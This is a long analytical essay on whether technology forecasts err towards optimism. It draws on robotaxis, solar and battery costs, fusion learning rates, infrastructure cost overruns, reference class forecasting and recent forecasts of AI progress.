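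Many forecasters described a car that people would buy and that would take them anywhere, which nobody sells. GM and Hyundai have both named 2030 for personal cars that drive themselves, so those forecasts can't be judged yet. The robotaxi companies that succeeded gave up part of the original idea. They own the cars, limit them to areas they have prepared for, and keep people on call to help. This let them start sooner, but each new city takes money and preparation, which is one reason robotaxis have spread more slowly than software usually does.

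Forecasts that self-driving cars would transform transport have fared worst. Most published forecasts of market share put automated vehicles at 10–25% of all vehicles by 2030. In the United States, 10% would be more than 28 million vehicles, while Waymo hopes to have 20,000 at the end of 2027. RethinkX expected driverless cars to account for 95% of passenger miles by about 2030, but all of Waymo's driving to date equals about 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. These forecasts depended on rides becoming much cheaper than owning a car. At San Francisco's fares, rides cost several times more than owning a car, and even at the $1.40 in the example, few families would sell their cars.

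In January 2025, Brooks gave Waymo two years to expand quickly, take customers from Uber, Lyft and taxis, and come close to making a profit. If it failed, he said, large-scale use of self-driving cars would be dead for a decade or two. With less than a month left, Waymo has expanded quickly, and its 15 million rides in 2025 suggest that it is taking customers from its competitors. It has also raised $21 billion from investors and lenders this year, so they presumably expect a profit, but Alphabet has not published the figures that would show whether Waymo is close to one.

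## Do technology forecasts usually err towards optimism?

Technology forecasts err in both directions. Forecasters expected fusion power, cultured meat, hydrogen cars and self-driving cars too early, but the costs of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries fell faster than nearly all of them had predicted. The direction of the error seems to depend on the kind of technology and on who is forecasting.

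### Costs that fell faster than forecast

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested two forecasting methods against actual 2019 costs. One was expert elicitation, a structured survey that asks specialists for estimates with ranges of uncertainty. The other used four statistical models, which extrapolate the past relationship between cost and either time or cumulative production. Meng and colleagues started the models at various past dates to see what they would have forecast.

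The six technologies were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyzer, a device that splits water to make hydrogen (CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*). For five of the six, the median forecasts were too pessimistic, as they were higher than the actual cost. The models' medians were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six. The experts were also overconfident. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should have contained the actual cost nine times in ten, but they did so much less often than the models' ranges.

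These six tests are not fully independent, because the same policies affected several of the technologies at once. The forecasts also covered at most ten years. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports the researchers' own warning against generalizing. Meng and colleagues think costs fell faster than expected because climate policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the forecasters' main error was to underestimate political support, whereas the American fusion planners of 1976 had counted on support that never came.

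The integrated assessment models that governments use to plan climate policy, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together, were further off. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) collected 2,905 projections from these models of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year.

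Over ten years, a cost decline of 2.6% a year adds up to 23%, and one of 15% a year adds up to 80%. Even if costs had fallen by 6% a year, solar systems in 2020 would have cost more than two and a half times what they did. Each model produces many scenarios, so the 2,905 projections are not independent, but it is still striking that none was too optimistic.

Solar costs had been dropping by roughly 10% a year for decades, so a projection of 2.6% assumed that progress would slow sharply. Way and colleagues blame two common assumptions. Many modelers set a "floor cost" below which solar could never fall, and actual costs then fell below one floor after another. Modelers also capped how fast solar power could grow.

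The cap matters because costs on a learning curve fall with cumulative production rather than with time. Published estimates of solar's learning rate average 23%, according to Gambhir and colleagues. At that rate, a cost decline of 2.6% a year implies that cumulative production grows by only about 7% a year. Solar output had grown by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. A modeler could therefore use the right learning rate and still get the date wrong by decades.

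Social pressure may also have played a part. Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, as solar's did.

More recent cost projections have also been too pessimistic. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, reviewed 40 studies containing 150 long-term scenarios for solar, wind and batteries. Most of the studies put the cost of large solar plants in 2050 at $160 to $630 per kilowatt, but the global average is already about $500, according to the reviewers' pv magazine article, *The future arrived early*. Batteries for storing electricity already cost less than most of the projections for 2030. The reviewers also trace the error to production, because learning rates have been fairly stable but modelers assume too few doublings of cumulative production.

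About half of the solar price projections for 2050 are above the 2023 price (pv magazine). These could still prove right if solar becomes more expensive, but they allow for no progress in more than 25 years. Solar prices have fallen by 14% a year over the past decade and battery prices by 20%, according to the Woodwell Climate Research Center (2026). The lower half of the projections could also still prove right, but if solar prices kept falling at the same rate, they would drop below even the lowest projection, $160, within eight years.

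Other forecasters have also had to lower their cost estimates. Around 2012, researchers working with the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) expected large American solar projects to cost about $2,500 per kilowatt in 2050. Such projects cost $1,000 in 2022, as one of the researchers recalls in NREL's *A Decade of Transformation*. Wind experts surveyed in 2020 gave cost estimates about 50% lower than those from a similar survey in 2015 (*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*).

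Energy modelers were too optimistic about solar power's rivals, expecting costs to fall further than they did and in some cases missing cost increases, according to RenewEconomy. Gambhir and colleagues also find that forecasters overestimated how much nuclear costs would fall, but underestimated the fall for offshore wind. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three. Modelers may have expected every technology to get moderately cheaper, when solar became much cheaper and nuclear power became more expensive.

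### Forecasts of military technology

Kott and Perconti offer a broader sample because they chose forecasts by publication date rather than by how the technology turned out. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76.

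| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

The 38 forecasts in the first three rows, which mostly concern information, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical effects averaged 0.65. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times if half-right forecasts count as successes, and about once in 30 times if they don't.

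In 2002, Albright reviewed forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and found a similar pattern. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to computing's sustained trend of rising capability and falling cost, which forecasters could already extrapolate in 1967. That seems plausible, though the sensors and radios in Kott and Perconti's sample may also have been closer to completion in the 1990s than the lasers and electromagnetic guns.

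These scores can reveal optimism but hardly any pessimism. Nearly all the forecasts said that some technology would exist by 2020, so they could be wrong only if it hadn't arrived by then. Such a forecast would have scored full marks even if the technology had arrived in 2005. Technologies that no one predicted are missing from the sample, as Kott and Perconti acknowledge. The low score for physical technologies is therefore evidence that forecasters expected many of them too early, but the high score for information technologies doesn't show that forecasters got the timing right.

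The marking was also generous, because a fully tested prototype counted as a success whatever it cost. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the forecast date, and found that only 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead came true, and 14% of longer ones. On the other hand, the Army scientists did their marking by 2018, so a few of the forecasts they marked as failures may have come true in the remaining two years.

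Solar panels and batteries are physical technologies too, and they did better than forecasters expected, so the distinction between information and physical technology does not explain the errors about cost. AI would also be hard to classify as one or the other, because it is software that needs a great many chips and power stations. Albright's point about sustained trends looks more useful than this distinction.

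### How far ahead can forecasters trust a trend?

Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts that ignore expert opinion and simply extend the past trend in cost. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Each forecast assumes that the average yearly change in this logarithm over the past m years will continue.

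Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. First, shocks accumulate. A bad year raises the cost from which all later years start, and nothing pulls it back to the old trend. Good and bad years partly cancel, so this part of the squared error grows in proportion to the number of years ahead, t. Second, the forecaster has measured the drift from a limited number of years and will have got it slightly wrong. That mistake repeats every year without canceling, so its contribution to the squared error grows with t². If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error is

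K²(t + t²/m)

More past data reduces the second term but not the first. For solar modules, K is about 0.15, so the yearly change in cost typically differs from the trend by about 15%. The table uses the formula to show the factor by which a typical forecast would be too high or too low.

| Years of past data | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
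| 33 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

With only five years of data, the cost in 20 years could easily be 4.5 times higher or lower than forecast. For a product whose cost falls by 10% a year, that would move the date of parity by about 15 years. Real errors are even larger because shocks tend to come in runs, which roughly doubles the squared error.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula by making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each from a past date and up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. The forecasts showed no clear bias towards optimism or pessimism at horizons up to 11 years. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, although fewer of the technologies had long enough records to test this.

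From data up to 2013, they forecast that solar module costs would keep falling by about 10% a year, or 63% in a decade. The Woodwell Climate Research Center reports a fall of 14% a year, which would be 78% in a decade. The forecast cost was therefore too high by a factor of about 1.7, the typical error in the table, though the comparison is rough because the 14% may not refer to modules alone. Extending the trend was still too pessimistic, but much less so than the climate models were.

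Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power. They judged improvement over each technology's whole record, which tends to exclude technologies that got cheaper for a while and then stopped. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to exclude. The results therefore measure how well trends persist among technologies that kept improving. Forecasts for a full set of technologies would probably have erred more towards optimism.

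All 53 also had years of recorded costs. Fusion power has none, and neither cultured meat nor robotaxis had any when most of the forecasts appeared. Without a trend to extend, forecasters had to guess both the starting cost and the rate of decline. That would explain large errors, but not why nearly all of them were in the same direction.

### Which technologies get cheap quickly

Solar modules and nuclear power both came into use in the 1950s. By 2013 the price per watt of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,300, while American nuclear power had become two or three times more expensive. Research on why learning rates differ so much has focused on three traits, which Gambhir and colleagues summarize.

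One factor is unit size, since small products tend to have higher learning rates than large ones. A factory that makes millions of solar panels can try a change and soon see the result, whereas a company that spends years building a single reactor cannot. Doubling the cumulative production of a small product also costs far less.

Design complexity slows learning because the parts of a complex product depend on one another. Improving one part may require changing several others and getting many suppliers to agree, so each round of improvement takes longer.

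The last trait is the need for customization. If every site needs its own design, much of what a builder learns on one project is useless on the next. Geothermal power, which makes electricity from underground heat, is an example. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, collected data on all 514 plants that have opened since 1950 and found costs for 206 of them. They estimate that costs rose by 20% with each doubling of capacity (90% range 3% to 41%). Rock, water and regulations differ from place to place, and one specialist told them that developers learn very little from other projects "unless they are right on your doorstep". Developers had also used up the best sites first, which raises the cost of later plants regardless of learning.

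Relying on expert elicitation, the IEA nevertheless projected in 2024 that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. Hopes for such a fall rest partly on new methods that would work in more kinds of rock. Mueller and colleagues doubt the projection because specialists rated the new methods as more complex than the old one and almost as dependent on local conditions. They are more hopeful about the United States, where the rock is more uniform and costs fell by an estimated 18% per doubling, though that figure is very uncertain. Nobody can check the forecast until 2035, but a fall that large would be a sharp break with the global record.

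Forecasters can also use a technology's traits to estimate its learning rate when it has no track record. Sievert and colleagues did this in 2024 for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They asked experts to rate each component's complexity and need for customization, then looked up the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. The advantage is that specialists know how complicated their equipment is, even if they are poor at predicting its price.

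Sievert and colleagues tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%, according to Mueller and colleagues. This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than a real forecast. Everyone knew by 2024 that solar panels had become cheap, and that knowledge may have shaped the system for matching traits to learning rates, which dates from 2020. Wide ranges are also more likely to overlap with the actual costs. Three technologies are too few to show that the method would have identified solar as a winner in 1990.

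These traits are not fixed either, and a technology's learning rate depends partly on how an industry decides to build it. South Korea, and France in the 1970s and 1980s, built series of standardized nuclear reactors with stable groups of suppliers, and their construction costs held steady or fell. Costs escalated in the United States, where utilities ordered customized designs.

Weak demand can also limit cost declines, as it did with fuel cells. A fuel-cell stack is made of many small identical cells, so its cost should fall quickly as production grows, and Bento's estimate of 20% per doubling of production was reasonable. Electrolyzers, which are roughly fuel cells running in reverse, do show a strong downward cost trend in Way and colleagues' data. But carmakers could not sell enough hydrogen cars to keep doubling production.

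### What the traits imply for fusion

Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich used this kind of evidence in 2026 to estimate a learning rate of 2% to 8% for fusion power plants. Earlier studies had assumed faster learning, and in IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, Tang described the discrepancy as large. The traits would suggest a low rate, since most planned fusion plants are large and very complex.

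The cost halves after about 8 doublings of cumulative production at a learning rate of 8%, and after about 34 at 2%. Counting from the first plant, 8% would require roughly 320 plants, somewhat fewer than the number of fission reactors now running in the world. A rate of 2% would require about 20 billion, so learning alone would never halve the cost at that rate. Solar panels, with a learning rate of 23%, need fewer than three doublings.

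The estimate leaves out the cost of the first plant, which matters just as much. If the first fusion plant produces electricity at 1.2 times the cost of its rival, and the rival's cost stays the same, the fifth plant would reach parity at a learning rate of 8%. If the first plant's electricity costs twice as much, parity takes 320 plants at the same learning rate. No one knows the starting cost, because no one has built a fusion plant, and the cost of a research machine such as ITER is a poor guide to it.

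It is also unclear whose plants should count towards the doublings, because fusion companies are pursuing different designs and a laser company may learn little from a tokamak. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, for electrolyzers, the same learning rate can give very different cost projections depending on how much learning carries over between designs and regions. If each fusion company learns mainly from its own plants, the industry would have to build several times as many plants to get the same cost reduction.

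The estimate could also be too low. Fusion might benefit from progress in other industries, such as better superconducting magnets or lasers, which is hard to model. A company might also find a small, simple design that could be built in a factory, which would make past technologies with large, complex plants the wrong comparison. But until someone shows that such a design works, a learning rate of 2% to 8% is a better starting assumption than the rate for solar panels.

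### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Fusion power, cultured meat, hydrogen cars and self-driving cars are not a fair sample of new technologies. They come to mind in a discussion of bad forecasts partly because they disappointed people. Even if forecasts were too pessimistic as often as they were too optimistic, four examples of excessive optimism would be easy to find.

Solar panels and batteries are just as unrepresentative. Researchers study them because they succeeded, and because checking a cost forecast requires actual costs. Such studies can't include technologies that never reached the market, however confident their promoters were. Way and colleagues say that for the vast majority of technologies, inflation-adjusted costs stay roughly constant. If so, solar is a famous exception, and most forecasts that a new product will soon become several times cheaper should turn out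 too optimistic.

A fairer test would collect every parity forecast from some past year, including those for products since forgotten. Kott and Perconti came closest to this, but they scored prototypes rather than costs. Without such a test, counting cases on either side proves little, and examining how the forecasts differed is more informative.

Companies seeking investors or customers made many of the forecasts for robotaxis, cultured meat and hydrogen cars, and they usually predicted a launch date. The solar projections came from modelers who had no product to sell and were estimating the future cost of something already on the market. So the solar and robotaxi forecasts differ in who made them and what they predicted, as well as in the technology.

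Forecasters with no commercial stake in a technology can err in either direction. Official and academic modelers were too optimistic about nuclear power. The IEA repeatedly underestimated how much solar power the world would install, and it may now be overestimating the progress of geothermal power. In these examples, the optimistic errors concern large, complex plants that builders adapt to each site.

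The record of plug-in cars suggests that who makes the forecast also matters. Batteries for these cars got cheaper faster than most people had forecast, but the United States still missed President Obama's goal of a million plug-in cars by 2015. This is only one example, and a political goal is not quite a forecast. But it shows that costs can fall faster than modelers expect while sales fall short of what promoters promised, so rapidly falling costs are not a good reason to trust a promoter's date.

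## Where does the optimism come from, and can it be corrected?

People who promote a new technology may give an early date for cost parity because they sincerely believe it or because they are misleading investors to raise money. Only the sincere ones will welcome a better forecasting method. Other errors arise later, when a cost estimate becomes a date in a headline.

### Raising money and believing the plan

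If the need for funding causes the optimism, people raising money should forecast earlier dates than people who aren't. This was true of self-driving cars, for which the median forecast was four years away among companies and six in published studies. But two years is a small gap, and some outsiders were more optimistic than the companies. RethinkX, for example, expected robotaxi rides to cost a fraction of what GM forecast.

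*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) scored forecasts by people who had no product to sell. Between 2001 and 2005, the editors of MIT's magazine Technology Review picked 40 technologies they said would "soon have a profound impact on the economy". Seven were too vague to score. Of the other 33, only four had sales above $10 billion by about 2015, and 14 had sales below $100 million. The editors also missed smartphones, cloud computing and six other technologies that passed $10 billion.

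Ten billion dollars is a high threshold, and some of the picks needed more time. Natural language processing, picked in 2001, was still a fairly small market in 2015 but now underlies AI chatbots. The list still suggests that people can be too optimistic when they have nothing to sell. Funk blames a habit of expecting new science to lead to new products, which is natural for editors who consult university researchers. Those researchers may have been seeking grants, so the test does not fully rule out a financial motive.

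The planning fallacy is the tendency to judge a project by its own plan rather than by how similar projects went. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team estimated it would need 18 to 30 months. When asked how long comparable teams had taken, a member who was an expert on curricula recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

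Nobody on that team was trying to impress an investor. The expert already knew the record of similar teams, but had not thought to use it. If this oversight causes the optimism, plans with many steps should go wrong most, because each step looks manageable by itself. A plan with five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, has only a 33% chance of every step finishing on time. Fusion fits this pattern, since the 1976 plan needed a series of machines to succeed in turn. Even NIF, which the US government did build, ignited its fuel about 12 years late.

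Knowing a lot about a technology doesn't seem to protect against optimism. *Past speculations of the future* reports that in German and Austrian surveys from the 1990s, the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who rated themselves a little lower. Either explanation could account for this, because the people who know most about a technology often work on it.

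### Evidence from roads and railways

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, has used construction costs to try to separate deliberate from sincere optimism. *Cost Underestimation in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion in 20 countries, with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

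Flyvbjerg and colleagues reason by elimination. Honest mistakes should produce about as many estimates that are too high as too low. Forecasters should also improve with experience, but the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Sincere optimism would push the errors in one direction, but the researchers find it hard to believe that a whole profession could fool itself for that long. They conclude that promoters understate costs on purpose to get projects approved, though they do not call this final proof.

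Interviews provide more direct evidence. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, describes a case that the researcher Martin Wachs heard from an American transit planner. She had estimated that a streetcar extension would carry 2,000 to 3,000 passengers a day. An elected official told her to forecast 12,000 to 15,000, the number he thought would win a federal grant, and when she refused he asked her boss to take her off the project. British planners also described pressure to keep cost estimates low. The interviews show that such lying happens, but they don't show how often.

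The statistics are less conclusive than they look, because honest errors can also produce a record of mostly overruns if officials favor projects that look cheap. Suppose ten cities each plan a rail line that will really cost £1 billion. Their estimates are honest, with errors in both directions and a standard deviation of 20%, and the government funds the five lowest. On average, the funded lines will cost about 20% more than estimated, and nearly nine in ten will overrun. Experience won't reduce these overruns unless the government learns to expect them. Flyvbjerg describes a similar process as "survival of the unfittest", but assumes that the low estimates are deliberate.

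Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, call the choice between error and lies as explanations for cost overruns a false dichotomy. According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they contrast Flyvbjerg's view with that of "evolutionists", who attribute overruns to changes in a project's scope between the first plan and completion. They would also measure overruns from the contract price, whereas Flyvbjerg measures them from the budget at approval. If a government approves a railway at £100 million, adds two stations, signs contracts for £125 million and finally pays £130 million, the overrun is 30% by Flyvbjerg's measure and 4% by theirs.

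Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the contract price is the right baseline for judging a builder, while the earlier estimate shows whether officials knew what they were approving. That is a good reason to use the earlier estimate, but it doesn't explain why the cost rose. Extra stations, for example, might reflect a change of mind, or a cost that the promoters foresaw and left out. Flyvbjerg suspects deliberate omission in many cases, since promoters often leave out safety and environmental work that they will have to add later.

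Flyvbjerg and colleagues also concede that the 258 projects are probably not representative. They think the true overruns are larger, because managers of the worst projects have reason to withhold their data. The two sides still disagreed in 2019. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) maintained that the case for the planning fallacy rests on methodological artifacts. In *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) complained that their critics had not responded to 13 of 14 alleged statistical errors.

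Flyvbjerg has softened his position since 2002. By 2006 he thought that sincere optimism explains more where political pressure is low, and deliberate understatement more where it is high. Both explanations place the cause in people's attitudes, so the details of each project are "rather irrelevant", as *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) summarizes his view. That seems too strong even for his own data, in which rail projects overran by more than twice as much as roads.

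Only some of this evidence applies to technologies that do not exist yet. Start-ups compete for investors much as cities compete for grants, so they have a similar incentive to understate costs. But builders finished all 258 projects, mostly with familiar methods, whereas a new technology may never work. The average overrun of 28% is therefore no guide to how late fusion will be. The sample also had too few private projects to compare with public ones, which matters because companies made most of the forecasts about cultured meat and robotaxis.

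The argument against sincere optimism is also weaker for new technologies. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that optimism would be a credible explanation if the forecasters were inexperienced. Road engineers can learn from thousands of finished roads, but a fusion researcher may see only one or two large machines completed in a career, and nobody has experience of launching the first product of its kind.

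### How an estimate becomes a bad forecast

A demonstration shows that something can work, perhaps only once and under favorable conditions. If people mistake demonstrations for products, most of the delay should come between the prototype and the first sale. This explanation fits self-driving cars best, since an uneventful press ride like GM's in 2017 is little evidence of how a car handles rare situations. It also fits hydrogen cars, because carmakers were showing about 15 prototypes a year a decade before they sold any. It does not fit fusion, because forecasters had no working power plant to judge from.

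The main problem with fuel-cell forecasts was that they quoted costs at production volumes nobody reached. The modeled cost of $45 per kilowatt assumed 500,000 systems a year. In such cases the engineering may be sound and the sales forecast wrong. RethinkX made a related mistake by spreading the cost of each robotaxi over about twice as many miles as Waymo's cars drive. Low volume is only part of the explanation for cultured meat, because no one has shown that even a full-size plant would reach cost parity.

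People also tend to drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. The fusion planners of 1976 made their dates depend on funding, and Mark Post's 2015 forecast for cultured meat depended on production scaling up. Without these conditions, the forecasts sounded more confident than they were. Restoring the conditions is fairer to the forecasters, but a reader who wants a date still needs to know how likely they are to be met.

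A forecast can be wrong even if the new product gets cheaper on schedule, because its rival may improve too. Fuel cells lost to batteries partly for this reason. The costs of beef and human drivers haven't fallen comparably, so improving rivals can't explain the missed dates for cultured meat and robotaxis. Ignoring a rival's improvement is the easiest of these mistakes to correct, since a forecaster only has to add a rate of improvement to the forecast.

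Finally, journalists can make a field look optimistic by quoting its boldest member. Suppose ten people forecast how long a product will take to reach cost parity. Their forecasts have a standard deviation of five years and average 15 years, which is correct. The earliest forecast will typically be about seven years, and it makes the best headline. Investors make the same kind of selection when they back the start-up with the most exciting schedule.

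If this were the whole explanation, a complete set of forecasts would be about right on average. McKinsey's surveys on self-driving cars suggest otherwise, because they included many people in the industry, not just the boldest, and the average date still slipped. The cultured meat dataset can't settle the question, because journalists compiled most of it from public statements.

### Reference class forecasting

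A reference class is a set of comparable past cases whose outcomes are used to predict a new one. In reference class forecasting, which grew out of Kahneman's work with Amos Tversky, the forecaster chooses the class, finds out how its members turned out, and places the new project within that range of outcomes.

Suppose a start-up says its product will be on sale in four years. An analyst finds ten similar forecasts from the past. Eight of the products launched, and dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait for each gives 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2, 2.5 and 3.5. The other two were abandoned. Only one of the ten products launched on time, so the start-up has about a 10% chance of meeting its date. The median ratio across all ten is 2, which gives an even chance of a launch within eight years. The chance of a launch within 14 years is 80%, and the chance that the product never launches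 is 20%.

Leaving out the two failures lowers the median ratio to 1.7, cuts the expected wait to about seven years, and removes the risk of failure from the estimate. Someone who collects only products that reached the market will make this mistake without noticing.

The British government adopted the method for transport projects in 2004. It requires planners to add a percentage, called an uplift, that depends on the type of project and the acceptable risk of an overrun.

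| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

A metro with an initial estimate of £300 million therefore needs a budget of £420 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £471 million for an 80% chance. (Flyvbjerg gives £504 million for the second figure, but that matches the 68% uplift for a 90% chance.) The first practical use of these uplifts was for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the uplifts instead and got £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance.

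It is less clear how well this correction works in practice. Ahiaga-Dagbui and Love, in *Toward a Systemic View to Cost Overrun Causation in Infrastructure Projects*, see no evidence that it has made cost estimates more reliable. Promoters who know that officials will add 40% to their estimate could start from a lower one. Flyvbjerg also acknowledges that contractors may spend a larger reserve just because it is there.

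For new technologies, choosing the reference class is the harder problem. Flyvbjerg accepts that this is difficult when a technology is unfamiliar, and the forecasters on the cultured meat panel could not agree on whether solar panels or biofuels were the better precedent.

The choice of reference class can matter more than everything else in the forecast. Suppose a product costs four times as much as its rival, the rival's cost stays the same, and the product's cumulative production doubles every two years. The product will reach parity in about 12 years if it belongs with technologies that have a 20% learning rate, but in about 54 years if it belongs with those at 5%. Averaging the two gives 33 years, which matches neither class, so it is better to report both dates and how likely each class is to be the right one.

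A rule for choosing the reference class would make it harder to pick a flattering one. Sievert and colleagues tested such a rule on solar and wind power, using experts' ratings of a technology's traits to determine the comparison. Mueller and colleagues consider the method promising. People can still argue about the ratings, but that is a narrower dispute than whether cultured meat is comparable to solar panels.

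### Giving experts a wider view

Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan (2021) proposed a way to improve expert elicitation. Engineers usually know their technology well but may know little about the policies, markets and public attitudes that will affect it. The method therefore combines their judgments with those of people who study technology adoption and public policy, and repeats the process over several rounds.

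In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. This is promising because experts' ranges are usually too narrow. But a wider range is an improvement only if it contains the true value more often, and checking that takes years. The briefings may also leave the middle of the range unchanged. If an expert widens a forecast from 2030–2034 to 2026–2038, a reader who wants a single year will still take away 2032.

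The method addresses mistakes that forecasters have made. Fusion planners misjudged how long generous funding would last, hydrogen carmakers underestimated the difficulty of building filling stations, and solar modelers underestimated political support. A good briefing might have drawn attention to all three problems, but it would do little to correct a forecaster who wants the date to sound early.

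### Making a wrong forecast expensive

Flyvbjerg argues that better methods won't help when forecasters gain from being wrong, and that whoever makes a bad forecast should bear the consequences. Flyvbjerg's proposals include independent reviews, professional penalties and, in the worst cases, criminal penalties. Flyvbjerg would also require large projects to raise at least a third of their money from private investors without a government guarantee, since investors who could lose money would check the forecasts.

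The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France counts against that last proposal. Its private owner told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction ran 80% over budget. Robotaxi companies also spent enormous sums of private money relying on forecasts that proved wrong. Private investors can be as optimistic as governments, and some expect to sell their shares before anyone finds out whether the forecast was right.

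A contract with penalties puts the risk of a missed deadline on the company that promised it. Helion has such a contract with Microsoft, although its terms may let Helion meet the deadline without supplying any electricity. To discourage optimistic dates, the penalty has to be large compared with the money the promise brings in. If an early date helps a start-up raise $500 million, and missing it costs $50 million, the start-up gains by promising the early date even if it is certain to miss it. A start-up that goes bankrupt may not pay the penalty.

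Prizes let a funder pay for a result without having to believe a forecast. They don't punish false forecasts, because a company that fails to win loses only what it spent trying. A government that offered to buy the first 10,000 metric tons of cultured meat sold at the price of beef would spend nothing on the purchase if parity never came. But the companies would still need investors to fund the work in the meantime, so they would still have a reason to promise an early date.

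Bets are the cheapest option, and they force people to be precise. Joseph Romm's bet against hydrogen cars specified a market share and a final year, while most carmakers were less specific. People who accept even odds also show that they think the event is at least about 50% likely, which a press release does not show. But a $1,000 bet is trivial to a company that is raising hundreds of millions, so bets are unlikely to change what its executives say in public. They are more useful to outsiders, because investors have some reason to doubt an executive's promise of a product by 2030 if the executive won't accept an even bet on that date.

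## Have forecasts about AI been too optimistic as well?

The earliest forecasts about AI were as over-optimistic as those about fusion. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Forecasts from the past few years have mostly underestimated progress, except those about jobs.

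### Faster progress than most people expected

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 94% by September. However, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of the year may prove too high.

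The largest error was about mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, about 28 years earlier than forecast.

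In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader test, asking 169 specialists and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions have resolved. Four of these concerned AI: scores on three tests of language models, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

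In the same tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had expected. The superforecasters' low estimates for AI therefore don't reflect general pessimism about technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

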